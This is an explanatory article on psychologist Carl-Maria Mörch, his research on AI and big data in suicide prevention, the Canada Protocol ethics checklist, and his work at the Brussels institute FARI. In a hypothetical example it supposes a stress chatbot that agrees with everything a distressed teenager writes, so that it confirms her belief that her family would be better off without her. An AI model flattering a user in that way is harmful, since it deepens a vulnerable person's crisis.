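# Carl-Maria Mörch: from suicide prevention research to AI ethics in Montreal and Brussels

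## Career: from online gambling regulation to an AI institute

Carl-Maria Mörch is a French-qualified psychologist who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly in mental health. In 2019 he completed a doctorate in Montreal on the use of AI in suicide prevention. The same research produced the Canada Protocol, an ethical checklist for using AI in that field. He later moved to Brussels and became co-director of FARI, an institute for AI, data and robotics that two of the city's universities set up together. A search under one spelling of his name may miss part of his work, because it appears in several forms: Carl Mörch at FARI, Carl Maria Morch on the title page of his thesis, and Carl-Maria Morch in an article inside the thesis.

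### The gambling regulator

Mörch has a master's degree in psychology from the ICP, the Catholic university in Paris, according to his author profile at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. He also spent a year working with the Autorité de régulation des jeux en ligne (ARJEL), which then supervised online gambling in France. In his doctoral thesis, *Big data, intelligence artificielle et prévention du suicide*, Morch (2019) traces the whole research project back to that year. He does not date it, but it must fall between 2010, when France created the authority, and 2017, when the literature searches for the thesis were under way.

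Problem gambling is gambling that a person cannot control even though it harms them. A psychologist usually sees it in person, after the gambler or a relative has asked for help. At ARJEL, Mörch's job was to help with prevention and with drawing up criteria for identifying problem gambling remotely, from players' online betting data. Every licensed operator in the country supplied this data, on a large scale and in real time. He also helped the gambling companies meet their legal duties on "responsible gambling".

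Data of this sort are examples of big data, a term for very large and growing collections of digital data and the methods for analysing them. Other examples are search queries, social media posts and health records. Besides size, Mörch considers how fast the data arrive, how fine-grained they are, and how far they allow someone to forecast events. Big data can also consist of metadata, or information about information, such as the time and place at which someone sent an email, without the email itself.

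Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns patterns from examples, rather than following rules written by people as in the older kind of AI. Mörch (2025) contrasts the two in *Intelligence Artificielle et Psychologie*, a set of webinar slides, using a colleague's example about sorting fruit. In the older approach, people have to supply knowledge about what counts as an apple or a banana. In machine learning, data are used to produce a model that sorts the fruit.

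In an invented gambling example, a specialist might write a rule that flags anyone who makes five deposits in one night. A learning program would instead analyze thousands of old accounts, some belonging to people who later sought treatment, and identify the habits that set those people apart. It can detect signs that no specialist thought of, but the specialist may be unable to explain why it flagged a particular player. Mörch writes only of "criteria" at ARJEL, which suggests rules written by specialists, though he also says that the job confronted him with both big data and AI.

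Mörch observes that people sometimes use "big data" and "AI" for the same techniques, and that "AI" was becoming the preferred term by the late 2010s.

At the regulator, Mörch became particularly interested in online gamblers who were identified as possibly suicidal or in psychological distress. Such cases might well trouble a psychologist, because these people had gone online to gamble, not to seek psychological help. They raised the questions of whether anyone should contact the gamblers, how much evidence that would require, and what help to offer. Mörch says he wanted his thesis to examine the ethical and social problems of using such technology to find or help people like these. His own account explains why he chose the subject, but he gives no figures for such players and doesn't say what ARJEL did about them, so it can't show how well the detection worked.

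### The doctorate in Montreal

He pursued the question at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), home of a research centre known by its French acronym, CRISE. The centre studies suicide, works to prevent it, and examines the moral questions raised by both. Mörch developed the method of his first thesis article with a CRISE team, and the article was meant to prepare for a wider research programme on suicide and digital technology.

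His supervisor was the suicide researcher Brian Mishara. In the thesis, Mörch thanks "Brian" for his guidance, material support and encouragement to try things. Mishara is listed last of eight authors on the first article, the position that usually goes to the senior researcher. He was interested in the technology well before AI became fashionable. By 2013 he and colleagues had written about helplines moving to online chat, and about states that tried, with little success, to block websites promoting suicide.

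According to Mörch, Quebec wanted to become the world capital of AI. It courted foreign technology companies through bodies such as Montréal International, hoped to create an international organisation to regulate AI and, together with the federal government, heavily subsidised research and investment. Elsewhere, Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, a possible five-billion-dollar fine for Facebook and the European Union's new data protection law had made privacy a matter of public debate. Mörch presents his thesis as an attempt to connect this paradox, massive investment alongside widespread worry, to psychology. Suicide was also a pressing problem in Quebec, which had one of the three highest provincial rates in Canada, at 13.3 deaths per 100,000 inhabitants.

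For his doctorate, Mörch first designed studies close to experiments, but he could not get access to the data they needed, which belonged to private companies that had partnerships with universities and associations in the United States. He also planned to evaluate suicide prevention at organisations that manage personal data, but found no suitable institution in Canada. At ARJEL he had worked with data from every licensed operator in France, but he had no such data for his doctorate, so he turned to the published literature and expert opinion.

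He submitted the result in June 2019. It consists of three articles: a review of how researchers were using big data and AI in suicide prevention, the checklist, and a discussion of the ethical problems. He could not obtain the data to test a system, which shaped the work from the start and is partly why he became a specialist in judging other people's systems.

### Postdoctoral work

In 2020 OBVIA, a Quebec-based observatory that studies the effects of AI and digital technology on society, awarded Mörch a postdoctoral fellowship. *Carl Mörch*, his profile at the Brussels institute FARI, places him in 2020–2021 at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. These were most likely one position, funded by OBVIA and hosted by the other two. He also remained at UQAM as a lecturer and adjunct professor.

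According to his profile at The Conversation, which dates from this period, Mörch wanted to turn general ethical principles into concrete lists of standards for areas where mistakes have serious consequences, such as health and finance. He was working on the ethical evaluation of free mobile apps and on the idea of "moral competence" in AI. He was also leading Reach Me, a project to improve pregnant women's access to prenatal services by text message. Unlike his other work, which dealt with the conduct of people who build technology, Reach Me offered a service directly to patients.

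Neither profile mentions the Algora Lab, a research group on AI ethics at the Université de Montréal. It is unclear whether he belonged to it and, if so, in what role.

### FARI

FARI began while Mörch was still a postdoctoral fellow. In March 2021 the heads of the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), which teaches mainly in French, and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), its Dutch-speaking counterpart, announced an "AI for the Common Good Institute", backed by two ministers of the Brussels region. According to VUB (2021), it would have a research hub, a think tank and a place where the public could try out AI, and would bring together more than 300 researchers. That figure is a poor measure of FARI's own size because it appears to count all members of the participating research groups at the two universities. There are ten such groups according to FARI (2026), in fields ranging from robotics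 and machine learning to law and social science. FARI is better understood as the body that links them to public administrations, companies and residents.

Public money pays for FARI, and the published sums seem contradictory because they overlap. The European Commission gives a budget of €9.91 million from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. VUB's *FARI receives €10 million relaunch funds to boost artificial intelligence in Brussels* rounds this up and spreads it over four years. Innoviris' *FARI* also gives a figure of ten million, but names three backers, which are the EU fund, Innoviris itself (the region's research funder) and Paradigm (the region's computing agency). The Commission describes those two agencies as the project's coordinators, so this is probably the same money, passed on through them. VUB's *With FARI, the Brussels government is investing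 in artificial intelligence* reports a grant of €5.1 million from Innoviris to the two universities. This grant belongs to the same national recovery plan and doesn't add to the total. In January 2022, the regional minister Bernard Clerfayt promised €3.6 million over four years, including €1 million for pilot projects. This sum may or may not be part of the ten million.

There were four pilots, and FARI outlined them at the event where Clerfayt spoke:

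- matching job seekers with vacancies, for the Brussels employment service;
- using data on animal sales to prevent illegal ones;
- simplifying administrative texts so that residents can understand them;
- drawing up a strategy and an action plan for AI in the region's public services.

The Commission reports that FARI completed all four in 2022. Their completion does not show whether job seekers found work sooner or whether fewer animals were traded illegally. FARI has also opened a test centre where researchers can meet companies and residents, and an "AI Academy" that trains public servants and other local groups. The recovery fund was temporary, and by the time of FARI's 2026 conference, the institute's website named the European Regional Development Fund and the Brussels region as funders.

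Mörch was at FARI by January 2022. An announcement from the institute that month lists him as "co-manager" alongside Hans de Canck, with Mörch's address at ULB and de Canck's at VUB, which fits the way the two universities share the institute. FARI held its first conference that summer. *What can the Brussels Capital Region do to foster responsible AI?*, by Mazijn, Gossé and colleagues and edited by Mörch, summarises the conference and makes recommendations for the region. By 2024, his speaker biography at the Science Summit gave his title as co-director. The change may have been a promotion or only a new name for the same job.

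Mörch is a co-director of FARI, a separate post from academic director. According to Avci and Jousset's *FARI new academic director board for 2025*, four professors have made up the academic board since 1 January 2025: Geoffrey Aerts, Tom Lenaerts, Gregory Lewkowicz and Ann Nowé. They oversee strategy. Hugues Bersini, an academic director since the institute's foundation, stepped down when the new board took over. The change did not affect Mörch, who was still co-director later that year. His profile lists his aims there as applied projects that serve Brussels and its inhabitants, more education about AI, and closer ties with civil society.

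### Other roles and present posts

In Brussels, Mörch also sits on the AI ethics and law board of AI4Belgium, a federal initiative to promote AI in the country. In CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers and laboratories, he belongs to the special interest group on ethics and co-chairs the Brussels office. Speaker biographies for the 2024 Science Summit and in OASC's *Carl Mörch*, for a 2025 conference of a network of cities, repeat these roles almost word for word from FARI's profile. They almost certainly derive from one text, so they are better evidence that he still used this description in those years than that he held each role.

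The most recent dated statement of Mörch's posts is in his slides of 14 October 2025 for a webinar addressed to fellow psychologists. He introduced himself as a psychologist (France) with a doctorate in psychology, at ULB, co-director of FARI and *professeur associé* in the psychology department at UQAM. In Quebec, a *professeur associé* is an outside scholar with a tie to the department, not a salaried associate professor, which is why his English profiles use "adjunct professor". He works in Brussels and took his doctorate in the UQAM department.

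The description above is good for October 2025, and probably for longer. FARI's conference of 23–24 November 2026 does not settle whether it all still holds. FARI's *Program & speakers*, the schedule for the first day, names two keynote speakers and the members of three panels, and Mörch is not among them. His name is also missing from FARI's *24 November*, but that schedule consists mostly of workshops and guided tours with no named hosts. His absence is weak evidence of a change, since a co-director may well organise a conference without speaking at it.

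## The doctoral thesis: how suicide researchers used AI and what they left out

Mörch turned to the published literature partly because he could not obtain the company data. He also says he had found almost no peer-reviewed work specifically on big data in suicide prevention, or on the problems it raises. So in the first of his three articles, he tried to establish what researchers in the field were doing with these tools.

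### The search

The article is a scoping review, a systematic search of the literature that maps what researchers have studied without pooling the results into one estimate. Mörch and seven colleagues searched four databases: PubMed for medicine, PsycINFO for psychology, Sociological Abstracts for the social sciences and IEEE Xplore for engineering. As far as they knew, no earlier review in suicide prevention had used IEEE Xplore, which includes conference papers, the form in which computer scientists often publish instead of journal articles. The team also searched for digital technology of every kind because the names of AI techniques change quickly. This returned many irrelevant results, including many papers on suicide bombers.

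| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| Results from the four databases | 4,891 |
| After removing duplicates | 3,356 |
| After dropping papers from before 2010 | 2,411 |
| After screening titles and abstracts | 419 |
| After removing papers that were irrelevant, unavailable or whole theses | 360 |
| After keeping only papers on AI or big data | 58 |

To check that they were applying the criteria in the same way, team members judged the same 20 records. Their agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are respectable, but 20 records is a very small test for a team that had to screen 2,411, and one or two different decisions would have changed the scores noticeably.

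Some of the review's figures are inconsistent. The team removed 49 papers from the 419, which leaves 370, not 360, and the article doesn't explain the missing ten. Its results for each database add up to 4,887. The abstract dates the review to January–June 2017, but the methods section gives May 2017 to June 2018 for data collection. Mörch still listed the review as an unpublished manuscript, which may be why nobody had caught these errors. They make the review hard to reproduce but probably don't undermine its main finding. Even if all ten missing papers had concerned AI and discussed ethics, about two-thirds of the enlarged sample would still not have discussed ethics.

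### What the 58 studies did

In 19 of the studies, researchers searched administrative or public databases for people at risk. In 18, they analysed language, for example in blogs and social media posts, to identify suicidal writers. In another 14, they tracked searches and posts across whole populations, which researchers call "infoveillance". They often did this with Google Trends, which shows how frequently people search for a term. The remaining seven used sensors or voice recordings. Electronic health records were the most common source of data (17 studies), ahead of web content and search queries (14) and social media (11).

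Few of these researchers proposed what to do after detecting suicide risk. One exception was the Durkheim Project, in which US veterans volunteered their Twitter and Facebook data and the system could alert health professionals.

The results were also hard to compare. Only 20 of the 58 papers gave enough statistical detail for a later meta-analysis, which pools results across studies. (The article's discussion section mistakenly says a third of the papers were inadequate, when it was about two thirds.) Some papers omitted precision, the share of flagged people who are at risk, and recall, the share of people at risk whom the system flags. Readers need both to tell a good detector from one that flags everybody.

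The central result is that in 45 of the 58 studies (77.6%), the researchers named no ethical issue in their use of AI or big data. Mörch's team did not count a statement that an ethics board had approved the work. That seems right, because such a statement doesn't show which problems the researchers met or how they handled them. But the figure covers only what the researchers published, so it doesn't show that they were careless. A researcher may have thought hard about consent, satisfied the board, and then used a short conference paper to describe the algorithm. Mörch himself points to the many conference papers and technical reports in the sample, though he still found the omission surprising in a field so used to moral dilemmas.

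The 77.6% figure is approximate. The three doctoral students who coded the papers all specialised in suicide prevention, but their training in ethics varied, and Mörch concedes that they may have caught the issues that authors labelled as ethical and missed subtler ones. The review counts 13 studies that raised an ethical issue, but its list of studies marks 14 and the third article names 15. Bruckner and colleagues' study of Google searches is listed as having raised none, yet Mörch takes one of his own ethical arguments from it. If 15 studies raised an issue, the share that raised none would fall to 74%, so "about three-quarters" is a safe description.

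Six of the 14 infoveillance papers raised an ethical issue, compared with three of the 18 that analysed language. The numbers are small, but the pattern is awkward because infoveillance mostly uses totals for a whole population, while analysing someone's language is a way of singling out a person.

### The ethical arguments

In the third article, Mörch and his supervisor Brian Mishara collected the issues that the minority had raised and added others from the wider literature. They arranged all of these issues under the headings of the checklist that forms the thesis's second article.

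Mörch distinguishes detection from diagnosis. Law or professional rules very often reserve diagnosis for trained people, and finding a pattern in a health record does not amount to examining a patient. Following Anderson and colleagues, who had used such records to monitor patients, he proposes putting the program's result in the clinical notes, where a clinician can weigh it with the rest of the patient's information. This keeps a clinician involved in the decision, though a busy one might simply defer to the software.

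Even a correct alert is of little use if nobody is available to respond, and false alarms can exhaust a service. Clinicians have since made the same point. In *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, a study of attitudes to software that flags suicide risk, 22 of 45 survey respondents and every interviewee had ethical concerns. The interviewees stressed that good, accessible care must exist before anyone turns the software on.

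Bruckner and colleagues' argument concerns the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about individuals from a pattern in a population. If suicides and searches about suicide rise in a region in the same month, the people searching weren't necessarily the people who died, since worried relatives, students and journalists search too. For similar reasons, Mörch doubts that findings from one culture apply to another. He also asks whether a tweet such as "I am sad" means what the same words would mean in a consulting room.

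A later review supports that last doubt. In *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026) assessed 18 detection models that drew on psychological variables. Some scored highly, but the reviewers judged 13 studies to be at high risk of bias, five at unclear risk and none at low risk. They also warn that a model can recognise suicidal language without being able to predict an attempt or a death.

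Suicide researchers usually held that anonymous data did not always require consent. The makers of a Welsh suicide database used records that others had already anonymised on this basis. This reasoning fails when somebody wants to help, because nobody can contact an anonymous person. Mörch also worried about data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal information. He warned that a private firm could label people as suicidal without any ethical oversight and then target them with advertising. He had not seen the suicide prevention literature discuss this risk, and he gave no example of it happening.

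The broadest argument is about paternalism. If protecting life justifies any means, then secret detection and intervention without free consent need no other justification. Mörch accepts that some countries may have ethical grounds for this approach, but he denies that it is the only approach or that it is legitimate everywhere. When the detector correctly identifies who is in crisis, there is a good objection to his view: a person in acute crisis may be unable to consent, and doctors in an emergency act anyway.

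### How often a detector would be right

A false positive is a person whom a detection system wrongly flags as at risk. Mörch calls this the main error in the field. The calculation below illustrates why, but it uses an assumed accuracy and does not come from the thesis.

At Quebec's rate of 13.3 suicides per 100,000 people a year, 133 people in a population of one million would die by suicide within a year. If the detector had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it would flag 90% of those people and correctly not flag 95% of everyone else.

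- It flags about 120 of the 133 and misses 13.
- It also flags 5% of the other 999,867 people, which is about 49,993.
- Of roughly 50,113 people flagged, then, about 120 die by suicide that year, or 1 in 419.

The figure is low more because suicide is rare than because the detector is poor. Even with a specificity of 99%, it would be only about 1 in 85.

Real systems do worse than the invented one. Spittal, Guo and colleagues pooled 53 studies in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025). In the cohort studies, which follow a whole group of people, the algorithms predicted suicide with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. With those values, the detector in the Quebec example would find 60 of the 133, and about 1 in 836 of the people it flagged would die by suicide that year.

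Some of the better results in this literature are partly due to study design. In a case-control study, researchers select people who have harmed themselves and compare them with people who have not, often in equal numbers, so self-harm is much more common in the sample than in the population. For self-harm, Spittal and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 82% in case-control studies and 46% in cohort studies.

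Detection looks better in groups at higher risk. About 2% of patients who leave hospital after treatment for self-harm die by suicide within a year. Among those a typical algorithm flagged, the share would be 11–17%. Spittal and colleagues still judge the algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than the older paper scales. Mörch had anticipated this problem and feared that online detection would multiply poorly validated tools. He cited a 2017 review of 35 traditional risk instruments, which found that only five had data good enough to pool and none reached an adequate standard.

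The harm a false positive does depends on what follows it. If the system only displays a helpline number, 50,000 errors may be tolerable, and the makers of the Durkheim Project thought the main danger was embarrassing people. Errors are more serious when they lead to a police visit or a hospital admission. Prediction may also deserve less weight. Orr, van Kessel and Parry (2023), in *Ethical Suicide Prevention in an Artificial Intelligence Driven Society*, suggest that timely contact with a patient may do more good than a fixed risk category. Spittal and colleagues would give everyone treated in hospital for self-harm an assessment of needs and proper aftercare, which requires no detector.

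### The recommendations, and what later reviews found

Mörch's best-known recommendation from this part of the thesis should be the simplest one, that journals in suicide prevention require a section on ethical considerations. Authors would describe the problems they met and what they did about them. He also wants researchers to:

- name every intermediary and service provider that handles sensitive data;
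- report precision and recall every time;
- work through worst-case scenarios, and test algorithms with inputs designed to fool them.

Mörch also suggests that any institution using AI or big data could be required to appoint someone responsible for ethics and consult the national privacy authority. He would give future suicide prevention workers more training in technology.

A compulsory section takes little effort to write and is easy to check. It could also turn into a paragraph that authors copy from one paper to the next, and Mörch had no evidence that such a rule changes how researchers behave. He could, however, expect it to leave a record for the next person who reviews the field.

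*Applications of Large Language Models in the Field of Suicide Prevention* (2025) is the closest of the later reviews to Mörch's. It is a scoping review of 43 studies that used large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to interpret or produce language. In 33 of the studies, researchers used the models to identify or classify signs of risk, much as the researchers in Mörch's sample had done with older techniques. Newer uses included drafting nursing care plans and answering questions from people at risk and their families.

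Fourteen of the 43 studies (33%) discussed ethics, compared with 22% in Mörch's review. This may be a real improvement, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. The two teams also used different criteria. The 2025 reviewers required some discussion of the implications rather than a passing mention, which is probably the stricter test, and they left out studies of electronic health records, the largest source of data in Mörch's sample. In both reviews, most papers did not discuss ethics. The divide between disciplines also persists. Of the 29 papers without a discussion of ethics, 18 came from computer engineering journals.

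Research on mental health more broadly shows little sign that a standard has taken hold. In *A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research*, Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues examined 129 studies that predict mental illness from social media, and described applied machine learning as lacking settled practices for research ethics. In *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 papers from language-technology conferences and journals. Half relied only on technical scores such as accuracy, and 36% did not discuss the limits of their own evaluation. Mörch had complained that authors left out such scores, but many of these newer papers report them without considering whether the results are clinically meaningful.

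Suicide researchers still usually use people's social media data without asking for their consent, a practice Mörch questioned. *Applications of Large Language Models in the Field of Suicide Prevention* covers 43 studies, 31 of which used social media data. The researchers asked the people who had written or posted the material for consent in only one of those 31.

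## The Canada Protocol: how the checklist was made and what it asks

The Canada Protocol is a 38-item checklist for people who build or use AI in mental health care or suicide prevention. Mörch had found that most researchers in suicide prevention named no ethical problem in their own use of AI, and the checklist is meant to help them notice such problems. Under each item, users describe a detail such as who is legally accountable for the system or what the team will do in a suicidal crisis.

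### The authors and their aim

Mörch made the checklist with Abhishek Gupta and Brian Mishara. Gupta was a machine learning engineer at Microsoft in Montreal, where he sat on an AI ethics review board. He also founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that teaches the public about AI and its effects on society. In an interview on the institute's site, he traced its origin to a United Nations summit in 2017, where he saw that Europe was well ahead of Canada on the subject.

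According to *Canada Protocol* (Mörch, Gupta and Mishara, 2019), Mörch led the research, wrote the paper and ran the validation; Gupta co-designed the checklist and helped choose the items; and Mishara supervised and revised. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The Canada Protocol* (2019) also lists Camille Vézy, a doctoral student in communication, among the developers, but does not describe her role.

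In his thesis, Mörch says he wanted to give computer scientists and mental health professionals a common language. He borrows the term "moral overload" from a report by the engineers' association IEEE. The term describes developers who feel overwhelmed by the ethical risks of their work and unequipped to deal with them. He hoped a short list would get developers thinking about ethics early, while they could still change the design. He calls this a bet, and he had no evidence yet that it would work.

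The checklist's term for an AI product, "Autonomous Intelligent System", comes from the same IEEE report. Despite the name, the product does not have to act on its own, and one item covers whether it does.

### From 450 issues to 44

Mörch and Gupta collected recommendations that other experts had made instead of writing new principles, because Mörch thought psychologists already had too many guidelines to know which to trust. They met twice a month for six months and extracted about 450 ethical issues. After they removed duplicates and anything too specific, unclear or purely technical, 329 remained. Each man sorted half of these by theme and checked the other's sorting.

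Mörch then cut the list to 44 items. He removed items that did not concern AI, were unrelated to mental health, applied only to the military, or were too technical for mental health professionals. Mishara revised the wording and grouping.

Mörch made that last cut alone, removing 285 items, or 87% of the list. His team had measured how well its members agreed in the literature review, but nobody measured agreement on this cut. He also did not publish the discarded items, so other researchers can't check whether he was right to remove them.

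The size of the cut makes more sense given what the two men had read. The paper's abstract mentions ten international reports on AI and ethics and two guides on mental health and technology. The public version refers to "over 40 reports", and the thesis to 79 documents. The ten reports were probably the core of the reading, and the 79 documents all of it. The thesis's list of sources includes the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, but also an AI textbook, papers on superintelligence and a news item about Google's plans for a "big red button". Much of this had little to do with psychiatric care.

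### The Delphi consultation

In a Delphi consultation, researchers survey experts in several anonymous rounds and show them the group's results between rounds. This lets the experts move towards agreement without deferring to the most eminent among them. The RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s, and health researchers often use it. Mörch's team chose two rounds because the experts only had to judge existing items rather than propose new ones.

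The first round ran from 15 April to 15 June 2018. The team invited 32 experts individually, including 12 who worked on suicide prevention and digital technology, 10 who worked on AI in mental health, five specialists in AI ethics and one professor of computer engineering. The team also advertised on two mailing lists with about 150 members in total. Sixteen people responded, one more than the minimum the team cites for a panel. Eight of them took part in the second round.

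The authors class all 16 panel members as specialists in technology for mental health or suicide prevention. They list none as an ethicist, which is odd for a panel on an ethics checklist, and patients were not among the groups invited.

Each expert could vote to keep an item as it was, change it or remove it. According to the methods section, the team would:

- keep an item if at least 80% voted to keep it as it was;
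- drop it if 50% or fewer voted to keep it as it was, or if at least 80% voted to remove it;
- rewrite anything in between and send it to the second round.

The results section gives a different rule, under which an item also qualified for rewriting if 50–80% of the panel voted to change it. If seven experts voted to keep an item, nine voted to change it and none voted to remove it, the team would drop it under the first rule, because only 44% voted to keep it as it was. Under the second, the team could rewrite it, which is surely what the panel wanted. The team published no votes for individual items, so it is unclear which rule they followed.

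After the first round, the team kept 12 items unchanged or with slight changes, rewrote 27 and dropped six. These add up to 45, but the authors never give that as the starting number. They give 43 in the abstract, 44 in most of the paper and 47 in one passage, and they told the panel it was 42. They also give the final number as both 38 and 40.

The questionnaires in the thesis explain most of this. The first has 45 items. Six then disappear, and a seventh, about generalising from aggregated data, seems to have been merged into the item on data transformation. That leaves 38, the number in the published checklist. The numbering evidently confused the team too, since the second questionnaire still contains the editing note "Where is #43??". These look like clerical errors and don't cast doubt on the final list.

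More importantly, after the first round the item on crisis planning gained a sentence about which behaviours and surroundings count as risky. It is missing from the second questionnaire, so the panel apparently never reviewed the new wording, though this may be the most important item on the list.

### The 38 items

| Category | Items | What the user describes, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system | 8 | Evidence for any claims about performance; worst-case tests; how users can complain |
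| Privacy and transparency | 8 | Who is legally accountable; how people give and withdraw consent; data about minors |
| Security | 6 | Who can see the data; how far the system acts on its own; when a human steps in |
| Health-related risks | 8 | The plan for a suicidal crisis; possible misuse; any relationship users may form with the system |
| Biases | 8 | Risks of discrimination; how the team avoided stigmatising language; detection errors |

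Most of the items are concrete. For "Evidence", a company that advertises an app as reducing anxiety would have to cite support for that claim. For "Consent withdrawal", it would explain what happens to a person's data when that person stops using the app. For "Embedded recording mechanism", it would specify when auditors or the authorities could see a log of everything the system does, like an aircraft's black box.

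"Type of care" is about whether the system helps provide the best available treatment or only the usual one, and by whose criteria. In the first draft, the user had to say whether the system provided "the most optimal care", a standard few products could meet. Under "Data selection", a team that trained its program on public tweets would consider how people who post publicly about their distress differ from those who keep it to themselves.

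Some items overlap unnecessarily, even though the authors wanted to keep the list simple. The user has to state who has access to the data three times, under "Data collection", "Third-parties" and "Audit trails".

### A chatbot and a distressed teenager

To see how the checklist works, suppose a company offers a chatbot to help adults cope with stress. A 15-year-old girl lies about her age and talks to it most nights. One night she writes that her family would be better off without her.

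Completing the checklist before launch would have made the company consider whether it held data about minors. It doesn't want such data, so under "Minors" it would describe how to remove any it had collected unintentionally. This would at least make the company acknowledge that teenagers will gain access. But the item covers only the girl's data, and deleting her records would not help her or make her safer.

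The checklist is most useful for crisis planning. The company has to list its criteria for risk and write down what happens when somebody meets them. Her message never mentions suicide, so someone must decide in advance whether a message like hers meets the criteria. If it does, they must also decide whether the chatbot should show a helpline number, alert a member of staff or carry on talking.

Next, the company would state whether she knows she is talking to a machine and how any relationship with it might affect her. She probably knows, and may still prefer it to her friends. Under two further items, the company would explain how and why the chatbot detects her emotions, whether the company has told her about this, and which feelings the chatbot may provoke. A chatbot that agrees with everything she writes might comfort her but also confirm her belief about her family.

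For detection errors, suppose that 100 of the chatbot's 10,000 users are in crisis. The detector flags 80 of them, along with 320 people who are not in crisis, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 20%. The company would report both figures and describe the consequences, which can include lost trust, for the 20 people the detector missed and the 320 it wrongly flagged. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* warns that repeated false alarms may leave patients feeling watched. A teenager who feels this way may stop writing to the chatbot.

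By the end of the checklist, the company has made several decisions it might otherwise have put off. But the checklist has no score or pass mark, and no outsider has to read the answers, so the company could write "we have no plan for a crisis", complete every other item and still launch.

People who have lived with suicidal despair have since given developers firmer advice in a tip sheet from UMass Chan Medical School, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (2026). They advise against giving the AI a name or sending daily reminders to use it, and they recommend building in breaks. They also oppose sending an ambulance or the police because an AI has flagged someone as at risk. A company whose chatbot has a name and sends a reminder every evening would be going against this advice, but the Canada Protocol would only require it to describe the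 relationship that might result. The difference now matters in practice, as Mörch himself was citing real cases of harm from chatbots by 2025.

In their defence, the authors say they favour "guidance over sanctioning", a sensible choice for three researchers with no power to sanction anybody. They modelled the protocol on PRISMA, a 27-item checklist for systematic reviews, which they say began as a way to raise awareness of what makes a review sound. But they are generous to their own tool in comparing it to PRISMA. Reviews that follow PRISMA are published, so editors and readers can see what is missing, whereas a company can keep its answers to the Canada Protocol private.

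### Reception, use and criticism

The panel rated the checklist's relevance at 4.06 out of 5 on average. It was much less confident that anyone would use it:

| Will they use it? | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| AI developers | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Mental health professionals | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The answers about use are more informative than the relevance score, because it is easy to call an ethics checklist relevant. Mörch and his colleagues wanted a tool that both clinicians and engineers could use, but few of the experts expected either group to use it, though most of the doubters were uncertain rather than opposed. The team concluded that the checklist might need a separate version for each group. The panel gave all these ratings to the 45-item draft in the first round, and nobody rated the final list.

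*Canada Protocol*, the version for the public (Mörch, Gupta and Mishara, 2018), describes the checklist as "scientifically validated". The Delphi consultation offers some evidence of content validity, meaning that experts find the items relevant and complete. It can't show that teams build safer products with the checklist than without it. One could test this by giving the checklist to half of a group of development teams and comparing the risks that each half identifies and fixes.

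Mörch and his coauthors acknowledge that expert opinion is subjective and that they had to replace some technical terms with simpler ones to reach a wide audience. They propose another Delphi consultation, with a larger panel and more engineers and ethicists, on whether people can apply the checklist.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* published the checklist in 2020. The inconsistencies above come from the 2019 preprint and the thesis, and some may have been corrected during the journal's review.

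Other researchers have cited the checklist, but there seems to be no published account of a team completing it for a real product. A citation can also mean little. For example, *Correlation Analysis of Community Governance and Mental Health Based on Big Data*, a paper on managing urban communities, repeats the checklist's abstract almost word for word and doesn't discuss it further.

Ethics tools generally have trouble attracting users. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (Hladíková, Martinho and Wang) attributes this to abstract language, poor accessibility and a lack of practical guidance. The Canada Protocol does well on the first two, since it is free, short and mostly in plain English. It is less abstract than the five principles, such as beneficence and justice, that *Is the Automation of Digital Mental Health Ethical?* (Vilaza and McCashin, 2021) applies to therapy chatbots. It is weaker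 on practical guidance, since it asks users to describe their crisis plan but gives no example of a good one.

Without enforcement, a checklist can still remind a well-meaning team of a risk it has overlooked. It does much less for a team that already knows about the risk and would rather not deal with it. *Predicting inmate suicidal behavior with an interpretable ensemble machine learning approach*, a study of prisoners, goes too far in arguing that guidelines without enforcement are useless.

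Such a team could also use a completed checklist to delay regulation if nobody verified it. *Design of Ethics Tools for AI Developers*, a web page that presents Mörch's work on the protocol, quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's complaint about "ethics washing", in which technology companies hold ethical debates for the same purpose.

### The Canadian guidance of 2025–2027

In October 2025 the Mental Health Commission of Canada and its partner, the Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction (CCSA), announced the country's first national guidance on AI in their field. CCSA's *Canada Gets its First National Guidance on AI* (2025) states that developers and users have no guidelines specific to mental health or substance use. Mörch's team had released the Canada Protocol seven years earlier. The statement suggests that the checklist had not become well known even in Canada, though it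 may be technically right, since Mörch and his co-authors insisted that they were writing a checklist and not guidelines.

In its call for bids, *Development of Criteria for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use with Mental Health* (2026), the Mental Health Commission of Canada seeks a contractor to turn ten "considerations" into practical criteria by 15 March 2027, on a budget of 60,000 Canadian dollars. Most of the ten, including informed consent, transparency, privacy, human oversight and bias, have counterparts in the Canada Protocol.

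One consideration is regular review and testing, while the Canada Protocol has an item on tests but none on repeating them. Another is human autonomy, which means the patient's ability to make decisions, whereas "Autonomy" in the Canada Protocol refers to the machine's autonomy. None of the ten headings mentions a suicidal crisis or a user's attachment to a chatbot, both of which Mörch's team covered in 2018.

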